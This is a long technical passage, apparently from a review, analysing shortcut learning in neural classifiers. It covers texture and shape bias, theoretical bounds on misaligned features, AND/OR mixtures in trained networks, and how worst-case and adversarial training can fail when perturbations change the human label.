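They also disagree about whether the networks' bias comes from architecture or from training. Modern training raised the accuracy of the same ResNet-50 architecture under local-shape suppression from 28 to 62 per cent. Geirhos and colleagues raised its shape bias on their own test from 22 to 81 per cent by training it on photographs repainted in random styles. Architecture alone cannot explain such large differences. Kayyam replies that this kind of training changes a network's behaviour but leaves the underlying mechanism in place, so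 the bias can return when the pictures change again. Researchers could test this prediction on new data without agreeing on a definition.

### Removing texture is easier than removing shape

Texture is easier to remove than shape, as Kayyam points out. An outline exists wherever two neighbouring regions differ, whatever fills them, so an elephant painted solid black on a white background still has its outline. Removing shape while keeping texture is harder because a texture has to fill some region, and that region has an outline.

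Several methods avoid this problem, but each has a drawback. Kayyam spreads the texture over the whole image, which removes the object's outline but increases the amount of texture. Ge and colleagues cut square patches that lie almost entirely inside the object and place four of them together. This removes the outline but keeps any eyes or spots inside the patches and adds straight edges where the patches meet. Shuffling a photograph has similar problems.

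At a small enough scale, texture cannot be separated from shape. The dots in a dotted texture are small circles, and removing them would leave no texture. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that completely separating texture from traces of shape remains an open challenge.

Removing texture also removes some shape cues. A black silhouette lacks the object's internal contours and shading, which people sometimes need to recognise it from an unusual view. The bilateral filter keeps more of these cues but leaves half of the texture. Still, a developer can come much closer to isolating shape than to isolating texture.

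This helps when people label by shape and f_m uses texture, because the developer then has to change texture and leave shape alone. The reverse is harder. Suppose people identify crops in aerial photographs by the texture of the field, but in the training data each crop also grows in fields with a particular outline. A developer would need to change the outlines while preserving the texture, but moving a boundary adds or removes some of the texture, and changing the small shapes inside the field could turn one crop into another.

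### Which condition texture can meet

When photographs are described by their pixels, texture cannot satisfy the separability of features condition, because people need some of the same pixels to see the shape. If the features are instead "shape" and "texture", the condition requires that people give the same label whatever the texture. Cutler and colleagues' rendering method comes close to this description because it can put any of their textures on any object. But people misnamed the shape in 8 per cent of the shaded pictures and 13 per cent of the flat ones. Without a test of the same objects in their normal textures, we can't tell how many of these errors the new textures caused.

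Separability of input space is more realistic, because it permits only changes that preserve the human label. Burgert and colleagues' filter nearly meets this condition, since people kept 98 per cent of their accuracy on the filtered photographs. However, the photographs were easy, selected mostly because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, and the 16 classes were broad.

Style transfer is riskier, and the human shape bias of 95.9 per cent doesn't prove it safe, because that figure excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, if people chose the shape's class for 70, the texture's class for 3 and another class for 27, their shape bias would be 95.9 per cent even though 30 pictures had lost their original label. Geirhos and colleagues report that a substantial fraction of their pictures seemed hard for both people and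 networks to recognise. Kim and colleagues give the example of a keyboard that disappears under elephant skin. A safe limit therefore depends on both the object and the new texture.

People sometimes rely on texture, as with the leopard's coat. Ge and colleagues note that texture is the most important cue for telling a zebra from a horse, but shape matters most for telling a zebra from a car painted with zebra stripes. Replacing the zebra's stripes with a plain brown coat would change the correct label in the first task but not in the second. For the first task, a developer could still vary the stripes slightly but couldn't remove them.

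Texture may carry nearly as much information as shape, even for classes that people distinguish by shape. Ge and colleagues selected 12 such classes, then trained one network on shape alone and another on texture patches alone. The shape network was 90 per cent accurate and the texture network 84 per cent. On 14 classes selected for their textures, the figures were 64 and 81 per cent. So a texture function can agree with f_h on most photographs even when people hardly need texture.

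### Medical and satellite images

The features a model relies on also vary with the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five medical and five satellite or aerial datasets and repeated the suppression tests. The medical models depended most on colour, except on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Removing texture had a moderate effect on images of tissue and blood cells but little effect on images of the retina and skin. The satellite and aerial models depended much more on texture, and less on local shape, than models for everyday photographs did. They also lost accuracy without colour.

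These differences make sense given the classes. Farmland and residential areas often look like repeated patterns from above, and colour can help doctors identify diseased tissue. Training a model to ignore texture or colour in these images could remove information that specialists use.

Satellite models that started from a network already trained on ImageNet depended slightly more on shape, and they lost up to 20 per cent less accuracy when texture or colour was removed. The features a model relies on therefore depend on its earlier training as well as the images it will classify.

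Burgert and colleagues did not test specialists on these images, so the results cannot show whether the models follow f_h or f_m. A model that loses accuracy without colour may be using the same signs of disease as a pathologist, or it may be recognising the stain that one laboratory uses.

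## Whether a trained model learns one labelling function or a mixture

A loss of accuracy on altered pictures is only indirect evidence about which labelling function a model follows. Wang and colleagues connect the question to later errors in their main theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on P_t ≤ training error + c(θ) + φ,

where φ is the sample-size term given earlier and c(θ) is the share of training inputs that the model gets right but would get wrong after some change to f_m's features:

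c(θ) = (1/n) Σ 1[θ(x) = y] · r(θ, x).

The sum runs over the n training examples. The first factor is 1 if the model labels x correctly, and r(θ, x) is 1 if the model gives some member of the perturbation set Q(x) a label other than y. Otherwise, each is 0.

For the drawings, Q(x) contains the same shape in both colours. The table shows the bound applied to the four functions that fit the training data perfectly.

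| The model says "triangle" for | Training error | c | Later error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles (shape function) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red drawings (colour function) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red triangles only (AND) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Everything except blue circles (OR) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The bound holds in every row. In the last three rows, c is twice the later error because it counts a training drawing if either colour would cause a mistake, while only half of the later drawings have the harmful colour. If every later triangle were blue and every later circle red, c would equal the later error.

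Older theory about moving a model from one distribution to another uses a distance D between the distributions instead of c. Each pair of candidate models disagrees on some set of inputs, and D is the largest difference between the two distributions in the share of inputs that fall in any such set. Red triangles and blue circles make up all of the training set and half of the later one, so D is 0.5 here. This equals the colour model's error, while c is 1 for that model. But D is also 0.5 for the shape model, which makes no errors, because D, unlike c, does not depend on what the model has learned.

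Wang and colleagues compared c and D on synthetic data. Half of the features determined the label through a nonlinear rule, a quarter were unrelated to it, and a quarter correlated with it only in the training data. Training error plus c was often closer to the test error than training error plus D was.

### The premise that rules out mixtures

The theorem assumes that whenever a non-constant trained model labels an input correctly, it has learned f_h or f_m at that input (Wang and colleagues' premise A3). A model has learned f at x if it agrees with f on every input that has the same values as x on A(f, x). For example, a model has learned the shape function at a red triangle only if it labels triangles of every colour correctly.

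The AND model violates this premise at red triangles. It labels them correctly, but it has learned neither the shape function, because it labels blue triangles as circles, nor the colour function, because it labels red circles as circles. The OR model violates the premise in the same way at blue circles. A3 therefore leaves only the shape and colour functions, although all four functions have zero training error and the bound holds for all of them.

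Although A3 applies to each input separately, it rules out a model that follows f_h on some inputs and f_m on others if the two functions use separate blocks of features and every combination is possible. A developer would want to know about such mixtures, but in this case A3 assumes they don't occur. Suppose a model has learned the scenery function at a picture of a cow in a meadow and the animal function at a picture of a camel on sand. It must then label everything in that meadow "cow" and label that camel "camel" in every scene. It can't do both for a picture of that camel in that meadow. So if the model has learned the scenery function at one cow, it must have learned it at every camel it labels correctly, and therefore at every cow it labels correctly.

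### Two gaps in the proof

The proof depends on Lemma A.1: if a model labels x correctly but has not learned f_h there, then some change to f_m's features makes the model's label wrong. As a result, c can count every training input that the model labels correctly without having learned f_h there.

Wang and colleagues prove the lemma by contradiction. By A3, a model that has not learned f_h at x has learned f_m, so it returns y for every input that shares f_m's active features with x. They then suppose that changing those features never alters the model's answer either, and conclude that it returns y for every input. This contradicts the assumption that the model isn't constant.

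Whether this follows depends on what happens to the other features during the change, which the printed definition of r leaves open. If they stay fixed, as in Q(x), it doesn't follow. At (1,1), the OR model returns 1 if either feature changes alone, so it meets both conditions. But it isn't constant, because it returns 0 at (0,0), where both features have changed. (The OR model has learned f_h at (1,1), so it is a counterexample to this step and not to the lemma.)

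If the other features may vary too, the step is valid but the bound becomes useless. Any model that isn't constant gives some input a label other than y, so every correctly labelled training input counts towards c, and c equals the training accuracy, even for the shape function. Training error plus c is then 1 for every such model, so the theorem only bounds the later error by 1 + φ.

With the other features fixed, a direct argument works without A3. Suppose the model reads only features in A(f_h, x) or A(f_m, x), and changing f_m's features never alters its answer at x. Let z be any input that shares f_h's active features with x, and let z′ be x with its values for the features in A(f_m, x) replaced by z's. The model reads the same values in z and z′, so it gives them the same label. Since z′ differs from x only in f_m's features, that label is y, which is also the correct label of z. The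 model has therefore learned f_h at x. This argument needs z′ to be a possible input, but it covers all four models in the table, including the two that A3 excludes.

The proof has a second gap where it moves from the training data to the target distribution. Suppose one training drawing in a hundred is an oval, which people class with the circles, and a model ignores colour, calls ovals triangles and gets everything else right. Its training error is 1 per cent and its c is zero, so with 10,000 drawings the bound comes to about 3 per cent. But if every drawing in the target distribution is an oval, the model's error there is 100 per cent.

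The theorem requires another condition relating the two distributions. One sufficient condition is that drawing inputs from P_s and changing only features outside A(f_h, x) would produce P_t. The original example meets this condition because repainting half the training drawings would give the later set.

### What a third feature does

The direct argument fails if the model relies on a feature that neither labelling function uses. Suppose the training triangles are also large and the training circles are small, and a model has learned to classify by size. Repainting a drawing never changes this model's answer, so c is zero. But if size is unrelated to shape in later drawings, the model is wrong half the time.

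Changing size and colour together would reveal the problem. The direct argument works for any set of changed features that includes everything the model uses outside A(f_h, x). But testing the features one at a time may not be enough. If a model takes a majority vote of colour, size and line thickness, and all three match the label in training, changing any one of them leaves the answer the same. Each test then gives a c of zero, even though the model does not use shape.

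Wang and colleagues expect real data to have more than one source of misaligned features and leave that case to future work. They also note that searching every possible change takes a lot of computation, and suggest stopping at the first change that alters the model's answer or using a fixed set of altered inputs. A fixed set can miss harmful changes and make c too small, so a low measured c shows only that the model withstood the changes tested. A high measured c proves that the model depends on something it shouldn't, provided the changes left f_h's features intact.

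### Predictivity and availability

The bound takes the trained model as given, so it can't be used to predict which function training will produce. In 2023, Hermann and colleagues attributed a network's use of a feature to how reliably the feature indicates the label (predictivity) and how easily the network can extract it (availability).

They built synthetic data in which each input combined two hidden numbers, a core feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time, and the sign of the shortcut matched the label no more often than that. Each number determined how far the input moved along a separate random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Multiplying the movement for the shortcut by a constant made the shortcut more available without making it a better predictor of the label.

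They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on a grid of 900 combinations. They measured a model's reliance on the shortcut as how closely its answers follow the shortcut's sign, minus how closely they follow the core feature's sign. The shortcut bias is the model's reliance minus that of the best possible classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1. They compare against the best classifier because neither feature predicts the label perfectly, so even that classifier uses both. Some mixing is therefore correct here, unlike in the triangle example, where shape alone determines the label.

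Deep networks often relied more on whichever feature was more available, even when it was less predictive, with a bias of 0.53 in one example. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core feature and matched the label 85 per cent of the time, the bias grew with the number of layers. Linear networks were less biased than networks with nonlinear units.

Hermann and colleagues also analysed very wide two-layer networks, and proved that linear ones are not biased towards the more available feature. A network with ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's strength in the input, and μ is the distance between its average value for a class and the dividing line, in standard deviations. A feature that matches the label 90 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.28, and one that matches it 85 per cent of the time has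 a μ of 1.04, so the network is more sensitive to the less reliable feature once that feature is more than about 1.24 times as strong in the input. But the theorem compares successive derivatives of a measure of sensitivity, and the first difference appears in the ninth. It therefore predicts which feature has more influence, but not that the difference is large. The proof also assumes that inputs in the same class vary very little.

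Hermann and colleagues found the same pattern in photographs of faces. They trained ResNet-18 to predict whether a face was labelled "attractive", and varied how well smiling predicted that label in the training set. As smiling became more predictive, accuracy fell sharply on faces where smiling and the label conflicted, and by much more than it would have for the best possible classifier.

### Networks that combine the two features

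A single bias score cannot distinguish a model that switches between two features from one that requires both. Telling them apart requires examining the model's answers for each combination of features separately. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) did this in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* with a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They trained it on Waterbirds and on photographs of dogs and cats in which 95 per cent of the cats and 5 per cent of the dogs were dark. The table gives the percentage of test pictures that the network labelled "waterbird" or "dog", averaged over five runs.

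| Animal | Scenery or coat | Labelled "waterbird" | Labelled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or dog | Water or light coat | 92.7 | 93.8 |
| Waterbird or dog | Land or dark coat | 47.2 | 93.8 |
| Landbird or cat | Water or light coat | 24.0 | 77.4 |
| Landbird or cat | Land or dark coat | 0.6 | 9.4 |

Neither network used a single feature. The second labelled dogs of both colours "dog", so it wasn't using coat colour alone, but it also labelled most light cats "dog". Its rule was roughly to label an animal "dog" if it was a dog or had a light coat, which is the OR function again. For Waterbirds, Lim and colleagues describe a model that labels an image "waterbird" only when the bird and the scenery both indicate one, which is the AND function.

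The next table shows how well four simple rules reproduce the networks' answers. The percentages are calculated from the figures above, with the four combinations weighted equally.

| Rule | Waterbirds | Dogs and cats |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the animal | 79 | 75 |
| Go by the scenery or coat | 67 | 67 |
| "Waterbird" or "dog" only if both features say so | 80 | 53 |
| "Waterbird" or "dog" if either feature says so | 66 | 89 |

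The mixture is clear for dogs and cats. For Waterbirds, the AND rule matches the network's answers barely better than the correct rule does, because the network labelled almost half of the waterbirds on land correctly. Lim and colleagues report a similarly small difference across the test set, where the AND rule matched about 83 per cent of the network's answers and the true labels matched about 82 per cent. Calling the network an AND model therefore hides much of the variation between pictures. These figures also describe groups of pictures, so they don't show how replacing a particular bird's background would change the network's answer.

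A network may learn a mixture partly because it fits the training data better than the shortcut alone. The scenery function mislabels about 5 per cent of the Waterbirds training images, while AND mislabels only the waterbirds on land, which are about 1.3 per cent. Coat colour alone mislabels 5 per cent of the dogs and cats, and the dark-cat rule mislabels 2.5 per cent. A network that has learned such a mixture can memorise the few training examples it still gets wrong.

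Lim and colleagues also explain why the more common combinations keep their influence after training has finished. They analyse a linear network whose inputs form clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If the centres of the clusters point in unrelated directions, the final network gives the direction of each cluster a weight of size

w = πm / (s + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from the origin, and s is the average variance within clusters.

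Suppose the distance m is 1, and compare a common cluster with 47.5 per cent of the data to a rare one with 2.5 per cent. If s is 1, their weights are 0.32 and 0.024, so the common cluster has 13 times the influence. If s is 0.001, the weights are 0.998 and 0.96, which are almost equal. Imbalance in the data therefore has a lasting effect on this network only if the pictures within each cluster vary.

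This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' result that linear networks are unbiased. They varied the strength of two features and assumed very little variation within classes, whereas Lim and colleagues varied the number of examples and allowed more variation within classes. Lim and colleagues also found that penalizing overconfident answers, which earlier work had proposed as a remedy for shortcuts, didn't remove the problem.

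The shortcut doesn't always influence a model much. In an experiment with coloured digits, colour matched the label 95 per cent of the time in training and half the time in testing. A small network reached about 92 per cent accuracy in testing, compared with more than 98 per cent for ordinary digits. Using colour alone would have given 50 per cent, so the network mostly relied on the digits' shapes.

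### Training as a game

The feature a network relies on can also change during training. Li and colleagues found that a network trained on coloured digits learned colour first and that the digits became dominant later. Colour accounted for 25.4 per cent of the variance in the images, compared with 16.6 per cent for the digit class, which may explain why the network learned colour first. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, while training on smaller batches reduced it.

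To explain the effect of batch size, they model training as a game in which each training example is a player. An example can strengthen either the core part of the network, which recognises digits, or the shortcut part, which recognises colour. The example's payoff is the fall in its own training error, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

The payoffs depend on how much training each part has already had. The table uses their formula with their simulation's starting values, where the shortcut part is well ahead (0.4 against 0.02). It also assumes that an example affects the other part half as strongly as its own.

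| An example that strengthens | Payoff if the rest strengthen the core part | Payoff if the rest strengthen the shortcut part |
|---|---|---|
| The core part | 1.18 | −0.59 |
| The shortcut part | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Both "all core" and "all shortcut" are stable, because switching a single example lowers that example's payoff. Every example has a higher payoff under "all core", but the shortcut is safer because, if the other examples are evenly split, strengthening the shortcut part has an average payoff of 0.44, compared with 0.30 for strengthening the core part.

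When the network trains on all the data at once, each example is matched against the average of the whole population. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the payoffs, the shortcut then wins in the long run. In small random batches, an example may be matched mostly against others with the same strategy. With one example per batch, it is matched only against itself, so the core strategy's payoff is 1.18 and the shortcut's is 0.59. They prove that the core strategy wins with random batches and enough data.

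The experiments give limited support to this account. A network trained on all the data at once reached 97.1 per cent accuracy on new images from the same distribution, and one trained in batches of 128 reached 98.1 per cent. Colour matched the label only 90 per cent of the time, so even the network trained on all the data at once must have used the digits. The theorem's "all shortcut" outcome therefore describes which part of the network keeps getting stronger, and the trained network can still be a mixture.

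The proofs also assume that the two features have separate subnetworks. To check this, Li and colleagues took a trained network with 32 neurons in its last hidden layer and retrained only the output layer, once for digits and once for colour. They added a penalty that favours using few neurons. The digit task used three neurons, and the colour task used one other neuron. This is weak evidence for separate subnetworks, because the penalty favours small sets of neurons, which are unlikely to overlap, and the two features could still share earlier layers.

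### Spanish prose and English code

In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, to distinguish Spanish code from English prose. The model could solve the task using either the language or the type of text. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

They repeated this with 37 features, including emotional tone, capital letters and lying, which gave 663 usable pairs. They trained on each pair in both arrangements, so another run used English code and Spanish prose, making 1,326 contests. They measured how strongly the model preferred one feature on the two missing combinations as the natural logarithm of the odds, so a preference of 5 means odds of about 150 to 1.

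A single strength score for each feature, like a chess rating, predicted which of two features would win in 92.4 per cent of the pairs not used to fit the scores. The figure was 96.5 per cent for probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. The two methods often ranked features differently, so a feature's strength depends on how the classifier is trained as well as on the text.

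An AND model would give Spanish prose and English code the same label, so it would follow language in one case and text type in the other. Averaging the two preferences could hide this split. But the preferences typically differed by only 1.3 on the logarithmic scale, while clear winners led by 5 or more. So in most contests with a clear winner, the model seems to have learned something close to a single labelling function, unlike the network trained on dogs and cats.

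Results were less consistent when the features were closely matched. In about 40 per cent of the fine-tuning runs with such features, the model gave almost every passage the same label and so used neither feature. Training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model followed. How the features were paired could matter too. A model trained to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones followed mood, but when the researchers paired confident with sad and hedged with happy, it followed confidence.

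Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest features. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn another feature that accompanies lies in its training data. Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually helped fine-tuned models but made little difference to probes. A language model wrote all the passages, and AI agents ran most of the experiments. The researchers thought their overall account had about an 80 per cent chance of being correct, and thought it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions was wrong.

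They also tried adding one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the weaker feature. Models then got the remaining combination right in 69 per cent of cases, but consistently failed when the other feature was much stronger. In the triangle example, adding blue triangles with the correct label rules out the colour function and AND, but a model can still fail by learning OR, which fits all the training data and mislabels red circles. Ruling out both AND and OR takes examples of blue triangles and red circles.

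## Training by perturbing the unwanted features, and how it fails under overlap

Developers don't need to collect the missing blue triangles and red circles, because they can recolour the drawings they already have. Worst-case training does this automatically. For each training input x with label y, the procedure:

1. searches the perturbation set Q(x) for the version z on which the model currently has the highest loss;
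2. gives z the original label y;
3. adjusts the model to reduce its loss on z.

The loss measures how badly the model's answer fits the label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the label. Suppose a model that relies mostly on colour gives "triangle" a probability of 0.9 for a red triangle and 0.2 for a blue one. The losses are 0.11 and 1.61, so the search selects the blue triangle, and the update makes the model more likely to label it a triangle.

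The method assumes separability in step 2, where nobody checks whether z still shows a triangle. The old label is sure to be right only if the two functions use different features or the permitted changes never alter the human label.

In symbols, Wang and colleagues look for the model θ that minimises

(1/n) Σ max ℓ(θ(z), y),

where ℓ is the loss, the sum runs over the n training examples, and the maximum is over all z in Q(x). They derive this as an upper bound on c(θ), the term for misaligned features in their theorem. If ℓ is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the connection is even closer. The sum then gives the share of training inputs that the model gets wrong in at least one permitted version. Either the model gets the input wrong as it stands, which counts towards the training error, or it gets the input right but some change makes it fail, which counts towards c(θ).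 So the worst-case error equals the training error plus c(θ), and reducing it lowers the whole bound apart from the sample-size term.

An exact search is possible for two colours but not for every permitted change to a photograph. When the permitted changes are small pixel changes, the method is usually called adversarial training, and the search typically takes about ten small steps in directions that increase the loss.

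### Random augmentation and reweighting

Random augmentation draws from Q(x) at random instead of searching it, and it also keeps the original label. Suppose a drawing can have any of 100 colours and the model fails on only one of them. A random draw picks that colour about once in a hundred updates, while an exact search finds it every time.

This makes worst-case training more vulnerable to wrong labels. Suppose that one of the 100 permitted versions of a triangle has become a circle but is still labelled "triangle", and that the model already follows f_h. Its loss is low on the 99 versions that are still triangles and high on the circle, which it correctly classifies as a circle. The search therefore always selects the mislabelled version. It finds mislabelled versions more reliably as the model's agreement with people improves.

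Reweighting creates no new pictures. It makes some of the existing examples count for more, as in the method that Sagawa and colleagues used to improve accuracy on the worst combination of bird and scenery. Wang and colleagues also describe a version that trains a second model to rely on easy patterns, then gives each example the weight

λ = ℓ_b / (ℓ_b + ℓ),

where ℓ_b is the second model's loss on the example and ℓ is the main model's. If the second model follows colour, a rare blue triangle might have ℓ_b = 1.8 and ℓ = 0.2, for a weight of 0.9. A red triangle with ℓ_b = 0.05 and ℓ = 0.2 would get a weight of 0.2.

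Reweighting doesn't change any pictures, so it can't introduce a wrong label, but it also can't supply a missing combination of features. Wang and colleagues' derivation requires that any input with zero probability in the training distribution also has zero probability after reweighting. If the training distribution contains no blue triangles, no choice of weights will add them.

### The nine-class experiment

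Wang and colleagues tested worst-case training on photographs from nine broad ImageNet classes, which they altered by filtering their frequencies. They also tested a method that discourages a network from keeping unwanted features in its internal representation, and then the two methods together. The table compares these with a plain network, a network trained on images repainted by style transfer, and AugMix, which applies random sequences of simple image changes and encourages the network to give consistent answers. All figures are percentages.

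| Method | Standard | Weighted | ImageNet-A | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 90.8 | 88.8 | 24.9 | 41.1 | 61.40 |
| Stylised images | 88.4 | 86.6 | 24.6 | 40.5 | 60.03 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 91.7 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 64.38 |
| Worst-case training | 92.5 | 91.3 | 28.5 | 43.0 | 63.83 |
| Representation method | 93.1 | 92.2 | 30.0 | 42.5 | 64.45 |
| Combined method | 93.3 | 92.0 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 64.53 |

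Standard accuracy is the ordinary test score. Weighted accuracy gives more weight to pictures with unusual textures. ImageNet-A is a collection of pictures that most networks trained on ImageNet get wrong. The last test uses sketches of ImageNet objects, collected separately from the photographs.

Worst-case training alone raised the plain network's average by 2.4 points, but adding it to the representation method raised that method's average by only 0.08. The combined method leads AugMix by only 0.15 points, and the table has one figure per method with no spread across training runs, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The lead also depends on which tests are included in the average. Without the sketches, AugMix leads by 72.0 to 71.6, and without ImageNet-A, the combined method leads by 76.2 to 75.3.

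Training on stylised images lowered all four scores, including the score on sketches, where ignoring texture should help. Style transfer may have removed features that identify the objects, or the stylised images may have been too unlike the test images. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

All four tests measure whether a network can recognise an object despite some change in its appearance. None contains pictures altered so that the correct answer changes, so none would reveal a network that had learned to ignore too much.

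### When the original label is wrong

Worst-case training can select a wrong model over the correct one, as in the earlier example where f_h is x₁ AND x₂ and f_m returns x₂. Suppose the training set contains equal numbers of (1,1), (1,0) and (0,0), and the developer permits flipping x₂ on every input.

| The model returns | Ordinary training error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ AND x₂ (f_h) | 0 | 2/3 |
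| x₂ (f_m) | 0 | 1 |
| x₁ | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Always 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The correct model changes its answer when x₂ flips at (1,1) or (1,0), as people would, and the procedure counts both changes as errors. Worst-case training rejects f_m, but it also rejects f_h in favour of a model that ignores x₂ and mislabels a third of the unaltered training set.

Something similar seems to happen with photographs. Addepalli and colleagues compared four adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 at perturbation limits of 8 and 16. People don't notice changes within the lower limit, but changes within the higher one can alter what they see while the training label stays the same. Raising the limit from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures for all four methods, from 81.1 to 64.9 per cent for the standard method and from 84.4 to 75.3 per cent for one that ends the search early.

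Training with the larger limit didn't always make models more robust either. Against a strong attack with changes of up to 16, a model trained with the TRADES method was 19.3 per cent accurate when the training limit was 8 and 10.1 per cent accurate when it was 16. Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of ordinary accuracy to the conflicting labels. That is plausible, but large changes also make training harder in other ways, which may explain some of the loss.

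### Digits that people read differently

The most direct evidence comes from pictures altered to change what people see. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced invariance-based adversarial examples. These are inputs altered so that the correct label changes but the model's answer does not, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reported that training against small changes could make networks more vulnerable to invariance-based examples.

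*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, tested this with human judges on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their algorithm takes a digit, such as an 8, and tries small shifts and rotations to find the most similar training image of a different digit. It then changes the 8 towards that image, within a limit on either how many pixels change or how much any pixel changes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

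The researchers made 100 altered digits for each type of limit, and one of them also edited 50 test digits by hand. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70 per cent of the people who labelled the digit gave it the same new label.

| Permitted change | Made by | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of pixels | Algorithm | 55% |
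| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Algorithm | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Algorithm | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

All the judges gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90 per cent agreed on each of the other two, so they were not simply careless. In the first row, the successful alterations changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels.

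Tramèr and colleagues then tested six networks on the digits whose most common human label had changed. Each network was 99 per cent accurate on unaltered digits. The next table shows how often three of the networks agreed with the new human label.

| Network | Few pixels changed | Changes up to 0.3 | Changes up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, limit 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
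| Binary-ABS, another robust design | 47% | 0% | 8% |

All five defended networks agreed with people less often than the undefended one did on every set. The middle column is based on only about 21 digits, so its exact percentages mean little, but the other columns show the same pattern. Some comparisons used larger changes than a network's defence covered.

Another network came with a mathematical guarantee that, for at least 87 per cent of the test digits, its answer would match the original label under any change to the pixels of up to 0.4. On the algorithm's 100 altered digits within that limit, it gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but agreed with the human labels on only 63 per cent (the paper's introduction gives 60 per cent). On the 50 digits edited by hand, it agreed with people 12 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would.

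The proof is correct. It guarantees that the answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set, which is useful only if the human label stays the same there too. Worst-case training worked almost perfectly for this network, but the perturbation set was wrong.

Reducing the limit doesn't seem to remove the problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with limits from 0 to 0.4 and found that they agreed with people less often as the limit rose. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 was also more vulnerable than an undefended one to changes of 0.3 or more, so it had learned to ignore changes larger than any it had trained on. Ordinary robustness, by contrast, hardly extends beyond the training limit.

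They also proved a claim by Addepalli and colleagues that finding a perfect measure of visual similarity is as hard as labelling the pictures. If a measure always put pictures with the same correct label closer together than pictures with different labels, anyone could correctly label a new picture by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Why the test set doesn't reveal the problem

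The guaranteed network did well on ordinary test images, even though it ignores changes large enough to turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues infer that the dataset contains "overly robust" features, which predict the label well and persist even through changes that would lead people to give a different label.

In their theoretical example, a feature x₁ determines the correct label and equals 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, x₂, equals 1 or −1. Among all possible inputs, x₂ matches the label barely more than half the time. But datasets leave out unusual inputs, which can make x₂ match the label about 95 per cent of the time.

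Now suppose training allows each feature to change by up to 0.99. Such a change can flip the sign of x₁ but never that of x₂.

| The model follows | Accuracy on the dataset | Accuracy after the worst change |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ (f_h) | about 100% | 0% |
| x₂ (f_m) | about 95% | about 95% |

Worst-case training therefore selects x₂. In this case it favours the misaligned function instead of removing it, because the misaligned feature is harder to change than the one people use. The model would still score 95 per cent on a held-out test set, since that set was tidied in the same way as the training data. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image may be a real example of such a feature. It is fairly good at identifying an 8 in that dataset and can withstand changes of 0.4, but it would probably be a poor clue to handwritten 8s in general.

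In this example, the developer could fix the problem by randomising x₂, so that only x₁ still predicts the label. Tramèr and colleagues tried a version of this by rotating and shifting the digits slightly as well as changing their pixels. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than an undefended network.

MNIST is an unusually simple dataset. Tramèr and colleagues chose it because it was then the only one on which anyone could train networks to resist large pixel changes, and they expected the trade-off to appear on harder tasks as robustness improved. They cite earlier work in which changing pixel values by 16 out of 255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes, so a network that ignored all changes of that size would misclassify one of the two images.

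### Average accuracy can hide losses in some classes

Random augmentation can also leave a picture with a label that no longer fits. Random cropping, a common technique for training image networks, cuts out part of a photograph, enlarges it and keeps the label. The strongest usual setting allows crops as small as 8 per cent of the original. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022), trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different limits on crop size, averaging the results over 20 runs. Stronger cropping raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68 to 46 per cent and on "academic gown" from 62 to 40 per cent.

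They found losses in 2.6 per cent of the 1,000 classes at a 99 per cent confidence level, whereas chance alone would produce at most about 1 per cent. The losses could carry over to other tasks. When they reused the networks to classify species in a different collection, stronger cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one species from 70 to 30 per cent.

Balestriero and colleagues prove that if altering some pictures changes their true label, a model that gives every altered picture its original label must differ from the true labelling function. How much alteration it takes to change the label seems to depend on the class. Six existing networks still recognised some classes from 8 per cent of the picture, but their accuracy on others began to fall when about half was missing. The test used networks, not people, so it only suggests where the human label would change.

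Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation, because weight decay also helped some classes and hurt others, even though it penalises large values in a network's parameters and doesn't change the pictures.

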